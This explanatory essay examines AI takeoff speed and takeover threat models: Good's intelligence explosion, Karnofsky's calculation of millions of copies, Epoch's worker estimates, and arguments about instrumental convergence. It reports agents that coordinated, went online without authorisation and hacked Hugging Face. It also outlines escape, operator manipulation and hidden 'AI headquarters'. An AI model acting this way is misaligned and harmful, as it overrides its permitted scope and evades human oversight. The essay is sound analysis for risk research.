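# How Takeoff Speed and Capability Thresholds Shape AI Risk and Oversight

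## The two cases and the terms needed to compare them

In discussions of AI risk, *takeoff* means the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. How long takeoff lasts and what AI systems can do at each point in it affect how much harm they could cause and what people could do to prevent it. Two imagined systems mark the ends of the range of possibilities.

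One case is a human-level AI that acts only through a single robot body. Suppose it works in a warehouse and reasons about as well as a capable colleague. It has two arms, runs on a battery, and can only be in one place. If it began to steal or turned violent, it could do roughly as much harm as one person. The people around it could get out, lock the door and call the police, much as they would with a dangerous person, or wait for its battery to run down.

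The other case is a superintelligence that runs on computers and has no particular body. It can copy itself onto any machine it gets access to. It can earn or steal money, use it to rent more computers, and put robots or hired people to work. Switching off one machine leaves the other copies running, and the superintelligence plans better than anyone trying to stop it.

The superintelligence is smarter than the robot, and it also has more copies, more resources and more ways to act. These differences can occur separately. For example, a human-level AI could run as ten thousand copies without any body, and a superintelligence could run on one disconnected computer, answering questions typed in by a single operator.

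### The basic terms

*Human-level AI* performs about as well as a capable person across most intellectual tasks. A small firm could have it do the bookkeeping, write customer letters and plan an office move, and expect roughly the work of a good new employee. The term requires this breadth, so a pocket calculator does not qualify, although it does arithmetic better than any person.

A *superintelligence* far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in law, engineering, persuasion and scientific research.

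*Takeoff speed* is the time between two such milestones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure it from near human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. If an AI that could do the small firm's work appeared one January, and an AI better than the world's leading lawyers, engineers and scientists appeared the next, takeoff would have lasted a year. They also suggest another endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. That could come much earlier or later than the first endpoint, so researchers who give different speeds may be using different milestones.

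A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which the risk changes or a new safeguard becomes necessary. For example, a car driver has to pass a further test to drive a heavy lorry, because the same mistake does more damage in a lorry. An AI developer might likewise decide in advance that if a model can break into computer networks unaided, it won't release the model until the company has better security.

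A *misaligned AI* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a call-centre AI told to shorten the queue may learn to hang up on callers, which requires neither malice nor much intelligence. *Oversight* is the ability of people and institutions to see what an AI does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. A supervisor has oversight of a refund system if they read each refund before the bank pays it, but not if they read the same list a month later, when it is too late to stop the payments.

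### Ability, power and intent

An AI's *ability* is what it can do when someone gives it a task, and its *power* is what it can bring about with the resources and position it has. People often call an AI "powerful" when they mean that it is clever. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both might understand markets equally well, but the second has more power. The paper rates power from 0 to 1, according to an agent's theoretical capacity to influence its environment. An agent that can only observe is near zero, and one with limited means of acting is below 0.33. The adviser that only recommends trades is hard to place on this scale, because clients who follow its advice will move the same millions.

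In the human case, much of power comes from outside the individual mind. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points to Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as signs of how much humans control their surroundings, and traces that control to human cognitive abilities working together with inherited culture and technology. A brilliant engineer alone on an island could build little more than a hut. This suggests that an intelligent AI on a disconnected computer would not have much power either. But an AI with an internet connection could draw on the same libraries, markets and factories that people have built up.

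*Automatic Authorities* (2024) also distinguishes two senses of power, "power to" and "power over". "Power to" is the capacity to bring about results. "Power over" is a relation between two parties, one of whom is subject to the other. A fairly simple program that decides which applicants a landlord sees has power over those applicants, though it has hardly any ability. A system's power can therefore exceed its ability as well as fall short of it, and a threshold based only on ability will miss simple systems that people have put in charge of something important.

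*Intent* is what the system, or the person using it, is trying to achieve. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency drives the harm. A commander may give a robot army the wrong order by mistake, or a terrorist may build swarms of killer drones on purpose. An AI may pursue aims that nobody gave it, or it may faithfully serve a malevolent organisation. The damage could look similar in all four cases, but they sort by agency because it indicates whether to direct prevention at scientists, states or the AI. They add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI (systems built for one domain), because narrow AI depends mainly on the humans who run it.

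The warehouse robot has human-level ability and little power, so it could do only limited harm even with the worst intent. The superintelligence has great ability and a way to turn it into power. The comparison probably depends most on how easily ability turns into power.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) identifies this as an early version of the idea that machines might pass quickly from the human level to something far beyond it. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and returned to it several times. In one version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine,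 teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is short enough to set out in full:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
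2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines can design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is partly a definition and partly a forecast, and the forecast failed. According to the quotation site organism.earth, Good thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. The missed date doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which only concerns what happens once the machine exists.

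Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute, but they cover only designing a machine, not producing one. A new design may need experiments, new chips or months of computation, and greater intelligence shortens these only to a degree.

Good left step 4 implicit, but Ord (2026) states it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first system has to build a second, the second a third, each more capable than the last. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement, and deliberately includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Repetition alone is therefore not enough to produce an explosion. Whether one occurs is a mathematical question that depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

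Another gap in Good's 1965 argument is that it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so strictly it describes what happens after superintelligence arrives. Using it to show that human-level AI will rapidly become superintelligent requires the added premise that human-level systems can also design better machines, perhaps by working in large numbers or at high speed. The 1962 version, with its educated baby Newton, comes closer to supplying that premise.

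Good was optimistic about the machine. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early, and he called it the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and objected to the condition, arguing that such a machine would not be anybody's tool. In present-day terms, Good's argument was about ability, and he mentioned alignment and oversight only briefly, as a condition.

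### Bostrom's framing of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom built on Good's picture by asking how long a machine would take to go from human-level intelligence to radical superintelligence. He distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes, hours or days. People could pass laws and build institutions during a slow takeoff, but could do almost nothing new during one that lasted only hours.

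Bostrom estimated takeoff speed by dividing the effort put into improving the system, which he called optimization power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, he expected effort to rise and difficulty to fall during takeoff. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. Effort would rise at first because a promising project attracts people and money, and later because the system would contribute to its own improvement. Difficulty might fall because a machine that had just reached the human level could make easy gains, for instance by reading the whole internet or moving to more hardware.

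Members of the same reading group found the second half of this argument weak. They asked why an AI that can read at enormous speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level, since developers would presumably have used any easy source of improvement as soon as they could. The sceptics have turned out to be largely right. Developers trained their models on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could do a working day's research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply of such text as a possible constraint on progress after 2028. The case for a fast takeoff therefore rests mostly on Bostrom's other reason, the AI's contribution to its own improvement.

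### Where current AI falls

Bostrom's question assumes that a machine reaches the human level at a particular moment. The AI systems of late 2026 make that moment hard to locate.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026) noted that some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun. It had not by the definition above, which requires a lead in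 nearly all intellectual tasks, because the proof was in only one field.

Leading models still fall short on ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the successors of both. None of the six, which included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the commentator Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym of human-level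 AI, and "jagged" fits because the model helps settle the Riemann hypothesis but falls short on routine office tasks.

Current systems also differ from the warehouse robot because they have no body and run in large numbers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, involving roughly 1,200 of its AI agents. OpenAI had set them cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. No single agent needed to be superintelligent for this. The agents were good enough at hacking, gained power by gaining access, and acted outside the scope OpenAI had intended.

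OpenAI may already have enough computing capacity to run AI systems equivalent to millions of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a human researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if we allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than present ones, which nobody has yet.

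AI has acquired some properties of the superintelligence case before others. It could be copied from early on, it has since become superhuman in some fields, and it is still not broadly reliable. Chan and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because systems that become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they do so generally would give society more time to respond. But hacking is also one of the fields where a narrow lead can do serious damage. We still need to ask which differences between the robot and the superintelligence create the danger, and how much time people would have to respond to each.

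## What a human-level AI could do in one body and as many copies

The warehouse robot looked manageable because it had a single body. The argument behind that impression has four premises:

1. The robot is in one place, so it can only harm what it can reach.
2. It thinks and moves at about a person's pace.
3. Several people can face it at once, so they outnumber it.
4. People can disable it by locking it in, breaking it or letting its battery run down.

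If all four are true, the robot can do about as much harm as one person in the same position. That is not very reassuring, because some people have done a great deal of harm.

### Individuals who caused great harm

On July 22, 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, eight with a bomb in Oslo and the rest in an attack on a summer camp. He had only one body and hundreds of campers outnumbered him, but he kept shooting for more than an hour, until armed police arrived and stopped him. He had left before the bomb in Oslo went off, so he did not need to be near those victims to kill them.

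A disease would stretch the first premise much further, because it spreads without its maker. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, an online discussion, includes the argument that an AI with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person, but with inhuman aims, could plausibly kill everyone without copying or improving itself. Hardly any such people have tried to kill all of humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it is weak evidence that it can't be done. One participant objected that such people have tried to wipe out particular groups and very few succeeded, and another replied that some did. But those who succeeded had armies and police forces, so they are poor evidence of what an AI in one body could do alone.

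Spies do harm by passing information to people who use it. In the 1940s the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union design details of the atomic bomb while working on it for the Allies, who could easily have locked him up had they known. A warehouse robot that secretly passed on customers' addresses would be in a similar position. It would be slow, alone and easy to switch off, but its owners would have no reason to do so while they didn't know about the leak.

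A dictator also has one body, but he can rule millions of people because most of them obey him or fear those who do. He depends on that obedience, since soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can obstruct his orders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the human support that someone needs to seize or consolidate power. An AI in one body would have to win over human followers much as an aspiring dictator does, and most aspiring dictators fail. It would have an easier time if it could rely on machines that carried out its instructions.

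The single-body argument therefore also requires that people notice what the robot is doing and that nobody else acts on its behalf. If both conditions hold and dangerous weapons are out of the robot's reach, the argument seems sound.

### The limits that a body sets today

Real humanoid robots are still well short of the imagined one. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes the Digit 5, a warehouse robot that can carry about 50 pounds. Earlier versions had to work behind physical barriers, but the Digit 5 senses people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid hitting them. It runs for 90 minutes on a charge and recharges in nine minutes, so it would stop working within an hour and a half if it couldn't get to its charger.

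Safety rules also limit robots' contact with people. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 version of the main standard for industrial robot installations sets maximum forces and pressures for such contact. The standard distinguishes clamping a person's hand from pushing an arm aside, because a clamped hand can't get away.

These standards do not properly cover robots that walk. BSI, the British standards body, says the industrial-robot standard leaves out the risks of moving around, and the driverless-truck standard excludes machines that balance themselves. ISO, the international standards organisation, has drafted a standard to fill the gap, but only for workplaces that bar or restrict public access. Novanta, a company helping to draft it, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean finishing in 2028.

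Walking also complicates the fourth premise. Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power to a walking humanoid can make it fall, which may be more dangerous to people nearby than the problem that prompted the shutdown.

So far, a robot's body has also limited the harm from accidents. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes a humanoid that accidentally kicked a child during a martial-arts show in China. The episode ended well, and the robot could only hurt someone within range of its leg. But accidents are weak evidence about a hostile robot, because a sensor that stops the robot near people is much less useful if the robot's own software can override it.

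### Robots on a network

Connecting a robot to the internet undermines the first premise even if the robot never leaves the warehouse, because it can send messages, place orders or try to break into other machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported a security flaw in several models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Researchers said an attacker who took over one robot could have it take over others nearby without further human involvement. Unitree said within days of the disclosure that it had completed most of the fixes. The attacker here is a person, but an AI that was good at hacking could exploit the same kind of flaw.

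The fourth premise fails if the robot's software runs somewhere else. If the AI controlling the warehouse robot runs in a data centre 500 miles away, smashing the robot leaves the AI intact, and it can carry on with another robot.

Remote control also lets people stop all the robots at once by switching off the data centre. Something like this happened by accident in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, when over a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at the same time. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That description doesn't identify the fault, but so many cars stopping together suggests that it was in something they shared.

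The single-body argument is therefore about a fairly unusual machine, one that runs its software only inside itself and isn't connected to anything else. Most AI doesn't have a body at all. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of just over 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Estimates of how many AI workers one company could run on its computers start at ten times that number.

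### What copying, speed, shared knowledge and coordination add

It takes about twenty years to raise and train a human engineer. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a developer that has trained one AI can immediately copy the "adult" version as often as its hardware allows, at very little expense. The copies can work in many places at once, and disabling one leaves the rest running. Someone could also copy an AI that controls a robot body by loading the same software into a second robot, or into a computer that simulates one.

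Copying an AI, by itself, only adds more of the same work. Ten thousand copies of a competent bookkeeper can keep the books of ten thousand firms, but they may still be unable to design a jet engine if none of them understands jet engines.

An AI that works ten times as fast as a person finishes a 40-hour week's work in four hours, and it can work all 168 hours of the week. Ten thousand such copies would do the work of about 420,000 people (10,000 × 10 × 168/40). Speed also helps with work that has to happen in order, where extra copies are little use because each step depends on the one before. It doesn't shorten the wait for concrete to set or for a customer to reply. Speed also makes supervision harder, since a manager who checks in once a day would find ten or more days' work already done.

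If copies of an AI shared knowledge, all of them could benefit from what one learned. Epoch AI suggests that millions of AI workers could accumulate knowledge much faster than people if they learned on the job and shared the results. Copying alone wouldn't spread this knowledge, because copies that start out identical go on to have different experiences. One copy learns from another only if they exchange notes or if a developer trains a later version on the records of both.

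A million copies that don't coordinate are separate workers, most of them busy with different customers' requests. If they coordinated, they could act as an organisation, with one copy helping with a plan while another looks for money and a third watches for investigators. Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without anyone asking them to, although this is weak evidence that millions could do the same for months.

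### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, combined these points in 2022 into an argument that AI could defeat all of humanity even if it were no smarter than people. He asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thought people would be right to worry about them, and that a similar number of AIs without bodies would be just as worrying. He set aside why AIs would attack and assumed they would coordinate to do so.

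His estimate of their number rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Once a developer has enough computers to train a human-level AI, it can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computation that such an AI would need. He supposed that the AI would arrive around 2036 and could do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the training computation would buy:

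10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, enough for the developer to run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age.

The total is measured in years of work, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the computers are. Computers that finished the training in three months could run about 1.2 billion copies at a time. The total also depends heavily on the estimates of the computing power needed to train the AI and to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and substituting hers would cut the total to 30 million. But his training figure is below her central estimate by a larger factor, so using her estimates for both would give more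 copies than he calculated.

One reader objected that a developer might spend nearly its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it worked, and that computing would keep getting cheaper.

Karnofsky thought the initial 300 million copies could quickly grow to billions by earning money to rent more hardware and researching how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thought this population could have an economy at least as large as the human one.

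### Estimates based on existing hardware

Karnofsky's figures describe a hypothetical future computer system. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its existing hardware. It divided an estimate of the text OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the amount needed to do one person's daily work.

Epoch AI estimated the daily output, in tokens, in two ways:

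- From hardware: OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips (a widely used AI processor) for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that allows somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens.
- From usage: ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter more for business customers who connect to the model directly, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

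Combining the two gave a middle estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

It is harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But a model may get less done per token than a person does. On a set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could run only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

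Chan and colleagues used the same method in September 2026 to get the estimate of 20 million researchers mentioned earlier. That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate from a year before, even though they assumed only about half the daily output. The difference comes from allowing far fewer tokens for a day's work. They based their token allowance on tests of AI research tasks, while Epoch AI based its own on general software tasks and the speed of human thought. The two ranges overlap almost entirely.

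Most of the difference between Karnofsky's 300 million copies and Epoch AI's 7 million comes from the hardware. At 10²⁵ operations a day, OpenAI's 2025 computers would have needed about 270 years to perform the 10³⁰ operations in his example. If each copy needs as much computation as he assumes, those computers could run about 1.2 million copies. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate, which is fairly close for such different methods.

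*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* gives a much lower number, about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 running at any one time in August 2025. But one instance may do the work of many people, because it can run day and night and write much faster than a person.

These figures don't mean OpenAI could replace millions of employees today. Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assumed future systems that match expert researchers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee more strictly, as an agent that works a full 40-hour week on its own initiative. It argues that the world's computers could support fewer of these than most people guess, though the number is growing quickly.

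Seven million AIs is also a small population compared with the one Karnofsky was worried about, which would rival humanity in number. It equals about 0.14% of the world's working-age people. But it is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer (2.1 million), and about 700 times the combined workforce of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at about 10,000. If they coordinated, 7 million AIs could overwhelm a company's security team, or speed up AI research, long before they could challenge a major country.

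### Objections to the argument from numbers

*People own the hardware.* Every copy needs a computer, and people can switch computers off. Karnofsky accepted that this would hinder hostile AIs but doubted that it would stop them. Businesses would want to keep the copies running because they were profitable, and might also put them in charge of robots and weapons. The AIs would then need only some property safe from shutdown, which he called an "AI headquarters". They might get it by recruiting human allies or by concealing their activity on a company's servers. He acknowledged that the scenario was speculative.

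Epoch AI's figures of seven million workers on 480,000 chips work out to about 15 workers per chip. At that rate, a group that secretly rented a thousand chips for its headquarters could run about 15,000 workers, as many as a large company employs. A thousand chips are much easier to hide than half a million, but far too few for the population Karnofsky had in mind. The group would have to grow to reach that size, which would make it easier to notice.

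It is less clear whether people would respond in time. Karnofsky compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader pointed out that the humans opposing an AI takeover could also mobilize quickly. Nearly everyone would lose from a takeover, which would give people a strong reason to unite that they usually lack in a civil war. The reader did not consider this a strong objection, given humanity's poor record of cooperating on global problems, but it does suggest that a visible threat is much less dangerous than one that stays hidden until it is ready.

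Keeping the number of copies low would not remove the danger either. Karnofsky cited the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If human-level AI existed but most computers were doing other things, a single escaped copy would have plenty of hardware to spread to and few other AIs competing for it.

*The copies may not cooperate.* People with similar upbringings still disagree, and AIs built by rival companies for different purposes might have little in common. If so, they could hold one another in check. The opposing argument in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* starts with copies of a single simulated human brain, which would have identical values and so might coordinate extraordinarily well. A reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested that even a very small difference in goals could break up an alliance between powerful AIs. Karnofsky replied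 that there was no clear answer, but that AIs trained in very similar ways had at least a reasonable chance of sharing goals.

Copies with identical goals won't always cooperate, because a goal can refer to the copy that holds it. Two copies that both want a certain company to fail can work together, but two that each want to control the same bank account for itself are rivals. The claim that copies would cooperate has the least evidence of any part of Karnofsky's argument, and his conclusion depends entirely on it, because millions of copies pursuing separate aims would cause many separate problems without forming an opposing side. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that exposes or stops one of them will probably work on the others.

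*The copies may be slow or expensive.* A participant in the same online discussion objected that people who imagine human-level AI tend to assume it is also very fast. For several decades, computers might instead run a human-level mind fifty times slower than a brain does. Developers might train such a system well before they could run it at a useful speed. Fifty slow copies could together answer as many letters as one person, but each would be too slow to hold a conversation or react in time to a guard coming through the door.

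Past experience with computers suggests that if human-level AI ran slowly at first, it would not stay slow for long. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* notes that speech recognition and real-time 3D graphics needed the most powerful computers for only a few years before they could run on ordinary ones. Current AI models are not slow or expensive on the tasks they can do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The first AI that can do everything a person can may cost far more than that to run. In that case, its developer could afford only a few copies at first, and people would have some time to study them before there were millions.

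## How a superintelligent AI could acquire resources and overpower opponents

Karnofsky's AIs were dangerous because there were so many of them. A superintelligence might manage with far fewer copies, because each one would be better than any person at gaining power. The argument that it could overpower everyone else has five premises:

1. The AI surpasses people in strategy, research, persuasion and hacking.
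2. It wants resources, because they help with almost any goal.
3. It has some way of acting on the world.
4. It turns its ability into resources faster than anyone can respond.
5. No opponent of similar strength stops it.

If all five are true, the AI will probably gain what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*. He defined this as technological and other advantages great enough for an AI "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*).

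### The abilities it would need

A superintelligence satisfies the first premise by definition, but a less capable system might satisfy enough of it. Sotala points out that an AI could have the abilities a takeover requires and be unremarkable at everything else. He calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. For example, an AI that could break into military networks at will would be dangerous even if it were bad at everyday planning.

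In some of these fields, AI may have little room to outperform humans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance plays such a large part in both that skilled people are already close to the limit.

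Existing tests of persuasion reveal little about whether an AI could talk people into something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some tested only whether people would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any help from an AI. But an AI with money may not need to be extraordinarily persuasive, since it could pay people to work for it.

### Whether it would want resources

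Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it chooses actions that tend to bring it about. A *final goal* is one it pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues as a means to something else.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, argued that AIs with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. For example, an AI built to calculate digits of π and one built to make paperclips could both do more with extra computers and electricity, and neither could do anything once switched off. Bostrom listed five such goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

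Bostrom argued that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources. Even a superintelligence that cared only about calculating digits of π would have a reason to take resources that people need and to get rid of anyone who might interfere. He concluded that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence was existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

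The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an AI may not pursue resources just because they would be useful to it. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling resources would delay the delivery. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources with very little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on the AI's desires, which Bostrom's argument treats as unknown.

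Gallow then tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligence named Sia. He gives each way the world could turn out, W, a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy her desires. Her expected utility for an act A is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability P(W) of each outcome if she does A:

expected utility of A = sum over all W of P(W) × D(W)

Sia prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Since nobody knows her desires, Gallow draws the numbers D(W) at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is carrying on with π.

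A series of choices gives a different result. Suppose Sia sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that she will pass up the first and wait. Random desires therefore favour acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow also finds that they favour acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, acts that preserve the desires themselves.

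He doesn't think these tendencies amount to wanting power, or even survival. Suppose Sia could choose between a safe option that ended the game and a round of Russian roulette that led to further choices if she lived. The tendency to keep choices open would push her towards the roulette.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of Bostrom's claim. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent could bring about and how reliably it could do so. If a stronger position allows everything a weaker one does and more, an agent will do at least as well in the stronger one, whatever its goals. But most real choices trade one kind of power for another, so the better choice depends on the agent's goals. An AI that finds most outcomes acceptable will want to guard against the few bad ones, while an AI that finds few outcomes acceptable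 will want to make those few more likely.

Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that has it can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is risky, instrumental convergence may predict little. The second premise is therefore most plausible when the fourth and fifth are true, since only an AI that can outpace its opponents could gain near-absolute power.

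An AI that seeks power may still stop well short of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would be useful to AIs, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with slightly wrong goals might have similar limits. His example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

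Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI agent will do in the middle of a task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did pursue power without authorisation, but they sought information rather than control over people.

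*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, an online essay, argues that predicting bad outcomes from AI requires a view on how AIs choose between plans. That choice depends on how training has shaped a particular system, not just on how useful resources are, so the second premise could be true of one superintelligence and false of another.

### How it could act on the world

A superintelligence on a disconnected computer has few ways to get resources. But it could escape through a technical flaw or by manipulating its operator. Sotala adds that its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, because they trusted it, or because they thought it wrong to confine it. Criminals might release it to cause harm, and someone close to death might do so in the hope of a cure.

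A superintelligent AI could also gain effective control while staying confined. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes a similar shift across society, in which companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but eventually machines run large parts of the economy.

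Kapoor argues, in an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, that even capable AI systems can wield real power only if people and institutions make choices that allow it. That seems right, but it is reassuring only if they choose well. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They give driverless cars as an example. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

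The record of driverless cars is better evidence about incompetent AI than about competent AI with the wrong goals. When an unsafe car crashes, the public finds out. But a misaligned AI adviser that gave excellent advice while it gathered influence would look like a good product, and the market would reward it until it acted against its owners.

### Whether intelligence brings power

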